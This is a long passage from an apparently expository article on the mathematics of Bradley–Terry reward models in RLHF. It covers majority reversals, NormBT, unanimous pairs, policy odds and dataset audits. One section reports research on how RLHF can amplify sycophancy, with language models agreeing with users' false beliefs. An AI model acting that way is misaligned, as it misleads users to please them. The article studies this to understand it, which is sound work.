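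A long vector has the largest pull at the start of training and very little at the end. At ℓ = 2, the insomnia pair reaches 95% with a warmth weight of 1.47, while the bread and tax pairs alone would set the weight at 1.19. At ℓ = 2.48, the insomnia pair also requires a weight of 1.19, so the model reproduces all three win rates. At larger ℓ, the insomnia pair fits with a weight below 1.19, so it pulls the weight down and the model overestimates the tax majority. As ℓ grows without limit, the prediction for the tax pair approaches 67.5%.

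Length matters only relative to other pairs. If the features recorded warmth in units a tenth the size, every warmth difference would be ten times larger and the fitted weight ten times smaller, so the predictions would not change. Weights of 1 and 2 match all three majorities at every ℓ in the table, so the requirement for pairwise majority consistency is the same in each case.

### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

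The top row of the table suggests that a short enough vector could leave even a unanimous comparison with almost no influence. Ge and colleagues use this to prove that fitting a linear reward model by minimising the total loss can violate *Pareto optimality*, the requirement that if every voter prefers one response to another, the fitted model must rank it higher. Their theorem shows the same for pairwise majority consistency. It covers a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, and holds even when every voter ranks every response and each ranking comes from a linear function of the features. With free rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality, as Noothigattu and colleagues showed.

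The construction starts from three responses with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Let two thirds of voters rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a. Ge and colleagues choose the majority's share to suit the loss, and two thirds works for Bradley–Terry. Two weights are enough to give a and b any rewards relative to c, so the fit is the same as with free rewards. All three win rates are two thirds, and by symmetry the gap x between a and b equals the gap between b and c. Setting the pulls to zero gives σ(x) + σ(2x) = 4/3, so x is about 0.47. The weights that produce these gaps are about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

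We next add a near-copy of each response. The copies a′ and b′ lie a tiny distance ε to the left of a and b, and c′ lies at c + (−ε, ε/2). The majority's own weights are (1, 3), and the minority's are (−1, 0). From best to worst, the majority's ranking is therefore a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the minority's is c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so everyone prefers c′ to c.

Six responses make fifteen pairs. Twelve are the original three comparisons, each repeated four times with tiny changes, so they keep the best weights close to (0.47, 0). The other three compare a response with its own copy, and since the features are nearly identical, the loss on those pairs is close to 0.69 per label whatever the weights. At (0.47, 0), the reward of c′ is 0.47ε below that of c. With ε = 0.01, the model predicts that 49.9% of people prefer c′, although everyone does.

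This gives a lower total loss than tying c′ with c, which would require the second weight to be twice the first. The best such weights would raise the loss on the other twelve pairs by about 0.048 per voter and lower the loss on the unanimous pair by about 0.002. The loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as its score gap grows, but the pair's pull per label can never exceed the length of its difference vector, which is 0.011 here.

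(In the printed proof the majority's weights are (1, 1), which would rank c′ below c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and that correcting it establishes the theorem.)

In this example, the majority's own weights respect every unanimous preference and every majority, so the failure does not come from using linear rewards. Ge and colleagues also give a rule that always finds weights satisfying both requirements when each voter's ranking is linear. The rule fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it chooses the response with the most majority wins from those that some suitable set of weights can put there.

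Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the counterexample to four responses by copying only one point, and they attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose a single voter compares three responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ), with δ very small. The voter puts (1, 0) first and cares mainly about the second feature, so (−δ, δ) comes ahead of (0, 0). Without a limit, the fit could match all three preferences by making the weights large. If the weight vector must have length 1, however, the best choice is close to (1, 0). That choice correctly orders the two pairs that include the first response, whose difference vectors are long, but gets the third pair wrong because its difference vector is short. When voters disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because a large score gap in either direction fits one group's preferences badly. Pairs whose difference vectors are long or point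 in common directions then have more influence on the fitted weights.

### Richer rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements still fail when the reward function is a polynomial of any fixed degree, with two features and three voters. In their construction, two voters share one ranking, and the third disagrees with them on every pair but one. The two responses in that pair have nearly identical features. The other responses are placed so that only one polynomial of the allowed degree produces the best-fitting rewards, and it gives the higher reward to the response in the pair that all three voters rank lower. The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree ten. Raising the degree enough therefore avoids the failure in any particular example, but a larger example makes the new degree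 fail too.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, provided the parameters stay within a suitable finite bound. This theorem covers only unanimity. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed architecture, which would bring it close to real reward models.

Richer features also have a drawback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the excess loss above the best achievable exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* is the divergence between the observed win rates and their average over all pairs that the features do not distinguish. The *agreement cost* is the divergence between that average and the model's prediction.

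A cycle shows how the embedding loss and the agreement cost trade off. Suppose three responses have the yes-or-no features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each beats the next with two thirds of the votes, with the third beating the first. If the model uses only the first feature, it cannot distinguish the first response from the third and must predict 50% for that pair. If it uses both features, it can distinguish all three, but it still cannot match the votes, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.08 and reward gaps around any cycle add up to zero. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

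The article also proves a lower bound on the agreement cost, in which each triple of responses contributes its squared cycle sum times the smallest p(1 − p) among its three pairs. Because p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss at a perfect fit, is largest for even pairs, a triple with one near-unanimous pair adds little to the bound. The article wrongly describes this factor as discounting cycles whose weakest pair is close to even.

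In the three-question example, the agreement cost comes instead from the linear weights. If the six answers have different feature vectors, the embedding loss is zero, and an unrestricted function of the features could match all three win rates. Linear weights leave an excess loss of about 0.02 per label, all of which counts as agreement cost even though the preferences are consistent. The article's experiments do not measure this kind of agreement cost, because they fit a free score to each group of responses with the same features.

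The other possible remedy is to change the data. For a voter with linear preferences, the direction of a difference vector determines which response the voter prefers, and its length determines only the scale at which the comparison enters the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider comparisons that cover all directions evenly. Even coverage is not enough if lengths vary with direction. They construct an example where unanimity fails, in which two groups of voters have weights that point in almost opposite directions and the lengths of the difference vectors follow an ellipse.

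If all directions are equally common, all lengths are equal, and at least two voters differ in direction, the fit does respect every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. A voter's loss then depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's own weight vector. If the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction that everyone prefers, at constant length, would reduce their angle to every voter's weights and so lower every voter's loss.

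The fitted model can still go against narrow majorities, because near-unanimous comparisons outweigh contested ones. The proof supposes that 51% of voters care only about the first feature and 49% only about the second. On half of all comparisons, one response is better on both features and wins 100% of the votes. On the other half, the features conflict and the majority is 51%. Weights of (1, 0) would match every majority. But the effects of the 51% comparisons nearly cancel, while the unanimous ones raise both weights equally, so the fitted weights are nearly equal. The model then predicts the minority's preference on almost half of the contested comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, since it would require the weights to jump from one feature to the other as one group's share passes 50%.

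Real features and real voters satisfy few of these assumptions, and sometimes no weights can match every majority. Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect unanimity and, apart from cycles, all majorities. Corrections for known responses don't help score new ones, so a second version of their method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of deliberation statements with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, so some of the Bradley–Terry fit's violations were avoidable with the same features.

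### Representation distance in trained reward models

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the role of the length of d in working reward models. This length is the distance between the two responses' final hidden states. In the final linear layer, the size of a label's pull is exactly the prediction error times this distance. For the rest of the network, the distance gives only an upper bound, and only if the network is smooth enough. In practice, the distance was still a good approximation. Its correlation with the size of the reward gap's gradient over the whole network was 0.93 for Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

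On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs in four categories, gradients grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient, whereas the responses in chat and safety pairs were much further apart. This makes sense because one response in a safety pair may refuse a request that the other fulfils, while the two programs in a reasoning pair may differ by only one character. In one example, a function for finding prime factors tests the wrong variable.

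Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the pair's current distance and μ is a running average of distances over recent batches. The training step treats this weight as a constant. The researchers compared NormBT with the ordinary loss and three variants. "Margin inside" subtracts m, the difference between the two responses' ratings, from the reward gap inside the loss, while "margin outside" multiplies the loss by m. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. They trained each model for one pass over about 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback (a collection of public datasets) or Skywork. The figures are percentages of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly.

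| Model and data | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Bradley–Terry | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| | Margin inside | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| | Margin outside | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| | Label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| | NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |
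| Llama, Unified-Feedback | Bradley–Terry | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 | 74.70 |
| | Margin inside | 97.77 | 47.59 | 81.28 | 69.97 | 74.15 |
| | Margin outside | 96.65 | 45.83 | 84.05 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| | Label smoothing | 95.53 | 49.78 | 79.73 | 72.52 | 74.39 |
| | NormBT | 96.93 | 49.78 | 84.19 | 76.93 | 76.96 |
| Gemma, Skywork | Bradley–Terry | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 | 78.63 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 | 80.12 |
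| Llama, Skywork | Bradley–Terry | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 | 80.31 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 | 81.48 |

(The article prints an average of 75.24 for Llama with the ordinary loss on Unified-Feedback, but the four scores average 74.70.)

NormBT has the highest average in all four settings, and most of the gain comes from reasoning, where it beats the ordinary loss by 3 to 8 points. On Skywork, the Llama model lost about two points on chat and one on safety. In a repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, NormBT gained 5.2 points on reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 on average (standard error 0.6). Where NormBT and the ordinary loss disagreed about a pair, NormBT's advantage was clearest at short distances. NormBT also scored 0.5 to 4 points higher overall on three harder benchmarks.

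Xie and colleagues tested several other techniques with Gemma on Unified-Feedback. Clipping large gradients brought the average to 72.69, while normalising the hidden state before the last layer (72.25) and penalising large rewards (72.23) made no difference. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the average from 69.95 to 73.46. They caution that a short distance can also mean that two responses are near-duplicates and the label is mostly noise, which NormBT would amplify. Their datasets were curated and excluded pairs with tied ratings.

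### Update size and the best fit

These results concern how far each pair moves the model during training, not where the pulls balance. In the length table, increasing ℓ from 0.1 to 2 makes the insomnia pair's initial pull twenty times stronger but cuts its pull at the best fit by more than half. A longer pair moves the weights more at each step, and each change in the weights moves the pair's own gap further, so its error disappears sooner.

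NormBT's weights affect the best fit in the same way as changing the number of labels on each pair. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces every win rate, the best fit stays the same and only the path to it changes. Otherwise, the best fit favours pairs with short vectors more, which is harmful if the short pair is the lopsided one. In the three-question example with the features held fixed, NormBT's weights would lower the prediction for the tax pair from 45.5% to 37% at ℓ = 0.5. At ℓ = 0.1, they would lower it from 50.9% to 27%, creating a reversal where the ordinary fit has none.

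Hollender and Kraiczy suggest dividing the difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This changes the gap instead of the label count. The prediction for the tax pair is then 46% at every length ℓ, so the reversal remains, as one would expect from their result on majorities.

The gains from NormBT may therefore come more from faster learning on short pairs than from a better optimum. This explanation is supported by one of the article's tests, in which removing the running average μ lowered the average score from 73.57 to 67.78. At any moment, μ multiplies every pair's loss by the same factor, which cannot change where the pulls balance but does change how far the model moves in a single pass through the data. RewardBench has a designated better response for every pair, so the study does not show whether NormBT preserves or reverses narrow majorities.

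Reversals at the best fit can also occur without extreme win rates. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which all log-odds are small, so every win rate is near one half. The Bradley–Terry fit then approaches a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The article gives an example in which this fit ranks a worse response above the best one. Because the curvature is about 0.25 for every pair, the outcome depends on the relative size of the log-odds, which pairs people compare, and how often.

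## What large reward gaps do to other predictions and to the trained policy

Even when a reward model agrees with every majority, a large reward gap can make its predictions for other pairs unstable and change how often the trained language model produces a response. When people agree unanimously, the likelihood may not determine how large the gap should be.

### Unanimous comparisons

A unanimous pair has infinite log-odds, but its fitted gap can still be finite. In the twenty-voter example, the fitted gap between A and C would be 2.28 if A won every comparison with C. Ford proved in 1957 that the fit is finite unless the items can be split into two groups, one of which wins every comparison with the other.

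Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this condition into a test for each pair. In the test, an arrow runs from i to j if i has beaten j at least once. If a path of arrows leads from i to j and another leads back, possibly through other items, the fitted gap is finite. If a path leads only from i to j, the fitted win rate of i over j is 100%. If no path leads either way, the data don't determine the win rate. The test is worth running before fitting because the usual fitting programs converge slowly or never when no finite solution exists.

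When rewards are computed from features with weights θ, the fit has no finite solution if some θ gives every chosen response at least as high a reward as the rejected one, and a strictly higher reward in at least one comparison. The three-question example has a finite solution even if everyone prefers the warmer insomnia answer, because some people dissent on the bread and tax questions. But a typical preference dataset has only one label per pair, and a large network may be able to fit all of them. Its reward gaps can then grow as long as training continues, including on pairs where more labels would have shown disagreement.

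Something other than the preferences then has to set the size of the gap. For example, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) adds a small number ε of imaginary wins to each side of every compared pair. In one example, item 1 beats item 4 in their only comparison. The fitted gap is ln((1 + ε)/ε), which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001, 2.4 for ε = 0.1 and 0.7 for ε = 1. The order of the four items stays the same. An earlier method also added ε to pairs that nobody had compared, and on the same data items 2 and 4 swapped places when ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

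The other option is to stop training early. Consider a unanimous pair that shares no features with any other, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. With small steps, the gap starts at zero and satisfies

e^Δ + Δ = 1 + ‖d‖² t.

Once the gap is large, it is close to ln(‖d‖² t), so doubling the training time adds about 0.7 and doubling the length of the difference vector adds about 1.4. Two pairs with the same unanimous label can therefore end up with quite different gaps because the representations of the two responses are farther apart in one pair than in the other.

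Early stopping has a theoretical justification. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies models that can fit every training label even though the underlying population is divided. It proves that stopping gradient descent at a suitable time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, whereas fitting every label risks poor calibration. The right stopping time depends on the data, so a developer would have to check the predicted win rates against repeated labels on held-out pairs.

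### Predictions for pairs that nobody compared

Suppose people compare i with k and k with j, but never i with j. Because odds multiply along a chain, the predicted win rate of i over j, written p(i, j), satisfies

p(i, j)/(1 − p(i, j)) = [p(i, k)/(1 − p(i, k))] × [p(k, j)/(1 − p(k, j))].

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, solve this for p(i, j) and ask how fast it changes with p(i, k). The derivative simplifies to

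p(i, j)(1 − p(i, j)) / [p(i, k)(1 − p(i, k))].

This derivative is large when p(i, k) is near 0 or 1 and p(i, j) is not, which requires two strong preferences that nearly cancel. If i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, the derivative is 22. If instead k beats j 99% of the time, i is almost certain to beat j and the derivative is 0.01.

In the article's example, k beats j with probability 0.02. A trained model with p(i, k) = 0.9801 then predicts that i beats j 50% of the time, while one with p(i, k) = 0.9999 predicts 99.5%. (The article prints about 0.96 for the second figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.) The predictions differ this much because the reward gap between i and k is 3.90 in the first model and 9.21 in the second, even though their values of p(i, k) are only two percentage points apart.

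How likely is an error of that size? Xu and Kankanhalli treat 0.9801 and 0.9999 as equal deviations from a true rate of 0.99, but the likelihood penalises them very differently. Overshooting to 0.9999 adds about twelve times as much loss per label as falling to 0.9801, because the one dissenter in a hundred becomes extremely improbable. Sampling noise seems a more realistic source of instability. Suppose 100 people compare i with k, another 100 compare j with k, and j wins 98 times. The prediction for i over j then depends on a couple of votes:

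| Wins for i over k | Predicted win rate of i over j, with no direct comparisons | The same, if 100 people compare i with j and split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 99 of 100 | 67% | 50% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 51% |

Direct comparisons remove nearly all of the instability. When people compare every pair equally often, a win rate affects the order of the rewards only linearly, so two more wins for i can have only a small effect.

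Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether the sensitivity appears in a trained language model. They wrote questions asking which of two animals the model prefers, using dogs, cats and birds in every possible order. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples comparing them. The share in which the second beat the third ranged from 0 to 1 across datasets, in steps of 0.05, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with three random seeds, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model instead of a separate reward model. They asked each trained model the relevant questions 200 times.

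The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. The same happened with a second model, Zephyr-7b-alpha. When the fixed win rate was 50% instead of 99%, the preferences changed closer to proportionally with the data, as the formula predicts.

But some of the large changes happened where the theory doesn't predict them. With the first animal beating the second 99% of the time, the formula gives the first a win rate over the third of 0% if the second never beats the third, 84% if it wins 5% of the time, and 92% if it wins 10%. Almost the whole jump should therefore occur across the first two or three datasets. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that existing biases in the language models and difficulties in optimisation may explain it. The experiment supports the broad claim that a 99% preference makes a trained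 model behave more erratically, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

Working reward models produce extreme predictions. On 8,552 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen response a win probability of at least 99% for 21% of pairs, compared with 2% for a smaller model from OpenAssistant. The Nvidia model also gave the chosen response less than a 5% chance of winning for 14% of pairs. Each pair has only one label, so these figures describe the models' confidence, not how many people would agree.

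Xu and Kankanhalli constructed a failure case with the Nvidia model. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill, and one reply asks why the user wants to know. Adding "I'm not sure I want to tell you" to that reply lowers its predicted win rate against a long harmful reply only from 99.9% to 98.2%. Against a short harmful reply, its win rate falls from 95% to 44%, so the harmful reply now scores higher. The added sentence lowers the reward by 3.3, which is hard to see in the first comparison because both win rates are close to 100%. I would treat this as a reason to inspect rewards as well as percentages, but it doesn't show that near-unanimous training comparisons caused the drop.

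They propose that developers either model strong preferences and accept less robustness, or weaken the preferences. They also recommend collecting rankings of three or more responses and fitting the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. But their proof concerns the probability of a complete ranking. For any two responses, Plackett–Luce with the same rewards predicts the same win rate as Bradley–Terry, with the same sensitivity.

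### How a reward gap changes the policy

The *policy* is the language model that developers train to earn high rewards. In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the base model it started from. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels:

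new odds of a over b = base odds × e^(Δ/β).

If the reward model fits a pair exactly, e^Δ equals the odds in the human vote, and training multiplies the policy's odds by the vote's odds raised to the power 1/β.

| Win rate of a over b | Reward gap | Multiplier at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | 16 | 1 million |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19 | 361 | 6 trillion |
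| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Suppose the base model is a thousand times more likely to write b than a. At β = 0.5, if a wins 95% of comparisons, the policy is still less likely to write a than b. If a wins 99%, the policy is almost ten times as likely to write a. The increase from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to a Borda score but multiplies the policy's odds of writing a over b by 27. Actual training only approximates this solution, so the table shows the direction and rough scale of the effect.

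Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can raise β if all the gaps are too large by the same factor. Changing β can't correct gaps that are too large relative to others. This is a problem for unanimous pairs because their gaps depend partly on training time and on the length of the difference vector.

The size of a reward gap matters only under some methods of using rewards. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. The same is true of training without a penalty, where *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the ideal policy always gives the top-scoring response. A large gap therefore matters most in the penalised training that developers commonly use, where the penalty is supposed to keep the policy moderate.

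The penalty fails completely when the reward gap is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for DPO. The reward gap in DPO is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one. The analysis assumes that each response appears in one comparison with one label and that the policy can set every response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of β, although a larger β slows this down.

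The preferred response does not necessarily become more likely either. The loss approaches its minimum as long as the probability of every rejected response becomes negligible relative to that of the chosen one, so nearly all the probability can move to responses outside the data. A separate reward model offers some protection because developers can regularise it before training the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes a similar point to Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, that removing the learned reward function also removes an important source of regularisation.

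### Average rewards and average win rates

Large gaps also affect which kinds of response become more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares replies that agree with a user's false belief with replies that correct it. If the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only slightly, agreeing replies become more common exactly when they have the higher average reward.

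Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is *well-specified*, meaning that some set of rewards reproduces every win rate, the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting replies has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. This average is taken over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, weighted by how often the base model would produce the pair. The signs match because each reward gap equals the pair's log-odds, which makes the two averages equal. Agreeing replies therefore don't always have the higher mean reward when people usually prefer them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the model is well-specified only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of responses.

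Suppose there are eleven equally likely agreeing replies and one correcting reply. Ten of the agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, and the eleventh wins only 1%. The average win rate is 54.6%, but the average log-odds are

(10 × 0.405 − 4.595)/11 = −0.05.

So the agreeing replies have the lower average reward, although ten of the eleven are more popular than the correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any average win rate below 100% if a few replies lose heavily enough. But with two kinds of agreeing reply, as in their proof, an average of 70% requires the unpopular kind to win less than about one comparison in 2,000. An average of 90% requires it to win less than one in 10¹⁹, a rate too low for any dataset to measure.

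The average reward also no longer reliably predicts how behavior changes once the policy moves further from the base model. If the base model agrees half the time in the eleven-reply example, agreement becomes slightly less common when β is above about 20, as expected from the average rewards. But at β = 1 it rises to 58%, because the unpopular reply can lose only the small probability it started with, while the other ten all gain.

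A near-unanimous win has no such limit. If the win rates are reversed, so that ten agreeing replies win 40% of the time against the correction and the eleventh wins 99%, the average win rate is only 45.4%. Yet at β = 1 the policy agrees with the user 91% of the time, and the eleventh reply alone makes up 85% of its output. Best-of-16 sampling would choose that reply about 52% of the time, even if its reward were only slightly above the correction's.

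When no rewards can match all the win rates, the average log-odds may differ in sign from the average gap in fitted rewards. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing replies, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07 on average. The positive average comes entirely from b's 98% win rate over d (log-odds of 3.89), since the other three pairs favour correction. The fitted model gives b a lead of only about 0.3 over d, which predicts a 58% win rate, so the other comparisons determine the sign. The likelihood gives the near-unanimous result much less weight than averaging log-odds would, as it did for the twenty voters.

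They also prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. If every observed and predicted win rate lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, then agreement has the higher mean reward whenever the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With win rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of one percentage point, the average log-odds must exceed 0.11. If win rates can reach 99%, that threshold rises to 1.01, so the guarantee is of little use for data with near-unanimous pairs.

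To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a large set of prompts containing a user's doubt or mistaken belief. Three open reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement as N grew, and on the others it produced less. Part of the difference in reward may reflect style, because the researchers used separate instructions to generate the two sets. The experiment didn't measure how people voted on these replies, so we can't tell from it whether a few lopsided comparisons or many mild ones produced the higher rewards.

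## How to find reversals in a real preference dataset

Finding reversals requires knowing which response in each pair most people prefer and which one the reward model scores higher. The rewards are easy to compute, but the majority preference is harder to establish because most datasets have too few votes per pair and some no longer contain the individual votes. An audit therefore starts with the labels, then fits the model, then changes the weight on lopsided pairs to see which of the model's rankings change.

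### 1. Check what the labels record

Preference files usually list a chosen and a rejected response for each pair. The format is the same whether the choice was one person's or a panel's majority, so a 3–2 split is recorded just like a 5–0 vote.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes merging split votes into one majority label as the standard approach. HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with three to five annotators per pair, originally included only merged scores and left out pairs with high disagreement, which an audit needs most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) later released the individual annotations, along with those for MultiPref, which has four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs. Datasets that keep each annotator's label are still scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026).

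Merging also changes what a reward model learns. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs with the same true win rate, and either one person or a five-person panel votes on each pair.

| True win rate | Labels favouring the preferred response, one voter per pair | The same, majority of five | Exact reward gap, one voter | Exact reward gap, majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
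| 80% | 80% | 94% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 2.94 | 6.76 |

Storing only the majority vote makes every group of pairs look more lopsided, but it can remove a reversal. Suppose each question in the three-question example represents a large group of similar pairs. With one voter per pair, the fit reverses the tax majority. With the majority vote of five people per pair, the bread preference looks almost as strong as the insomnia preference, and the model gives the higher reward to the more detailed tax answer, which most people prefer. Larger panels bring the fit closer to counting majorities.

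Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF respects majorities in practice because of how developers collect labels. Their theorem assumes that exactly one person compares each pair of responses, though different people may label different pairs and the labels may form cycles. It also assumes that each response has its own free reward parameter and that every pair has the same weight. Under these conditions, the fit reproduces any ranking that agrees with all the labels, and a response that beats every other gets the highest reward. If several people vote on each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting to the majority's choice, which keeps both guarantees.

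The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population's preferences. Suppose that, for each pair in the twenty-voter example, we pick one voter at random to label it. The fit then ranks A above B 43% of the time, contradicting the majority of the twenty, and ties them 12% of the time. Small panels help only a little. When the true win rate is 55%, the majority of a five-person panel picks the less popular response 41% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of paying a second annotator.

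### 2. Put intervals on the win rates

A handful of votes says little about a win rate. These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals:

| Votes for the preferred response | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45–65% |

A panel of five will vote 5–0, in one direction or the other, on about 7% of pairs with a true win rate of 55%. How often this misleads an auditor depends on how common such contested pairs are. If half the pairs in a dataset have a true win rate of 55% and half have 95%, contested pairs make up 8% of the unanimous panels. If nine in ten pairs are contested, they make up 44%.

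Real annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judged the aesthetic quality of each pair of images, and they were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

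It takes 36 unanimous votes to show with 95% confidence that a win rate is above 90%, and about 400 votes to show that a 55% majority is a majority at all. Few developers would pay for that many votes on a large number of pairs, so most of the audit has to rely on groups of pairs, and verdicts about individual pairs remain provisional.

The voters also have to come from the population whose majority matters. In MultiPref, two of the four votes on each pair come from crowdworkers and two from experts. *Whose Gold?* compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, and found that the groups still disagreed substantially. A reward model that contradicts the crowdworkers on such a pair may be agreeing with the experts.

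### 3. Fit the model and measure agreement by win rate

If each pair has several votes, one can fit the model to the vote shares, known as *soft labels*. In practice, this may not improve a reward model much. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen vote per pair to imitate ordinary data collection. They also computed each pair's agreement score from all four votes, counting a slight preference as half a clear one. Using these scores as soft labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.5 percentage points, while soft labels based on the average opinion of all four annotators lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

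The same agreement scores were more useful as a ranking. ResponseRank sorts small groups of comparisons by preference strength and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the stronger ones, without specifying how large the gaps should be. Ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.6% to 55.6%. Ranking by the strength annotators reported added only 0.6 points, which was not significant.

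The soft labels in this experiment, however, reflect how strongly annotators prefer a response, so they can differ from win rates. If all four annotators slightly prefer a response, its agreement score is ½ and its soft label is 75%, but its win rate is 100%. So the experiment doesn't directly test a fit to win rates. It does suggest that, with four votes per pair, the order of preference strengths is more reliable than their exact size.

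The next step is to compare the fitted model with votes on prompts held out of training, separately for each range of win rates. The votes used to assign a pair to a range should be different from the votes used to test the model, or the audit will report many false reversals. For example, if a pair has a true win rate of 55% and a panel splits 3–2, the panel's majority matches the true majority only 55% of the time, so a perfect model would contradict 45% of such panels.

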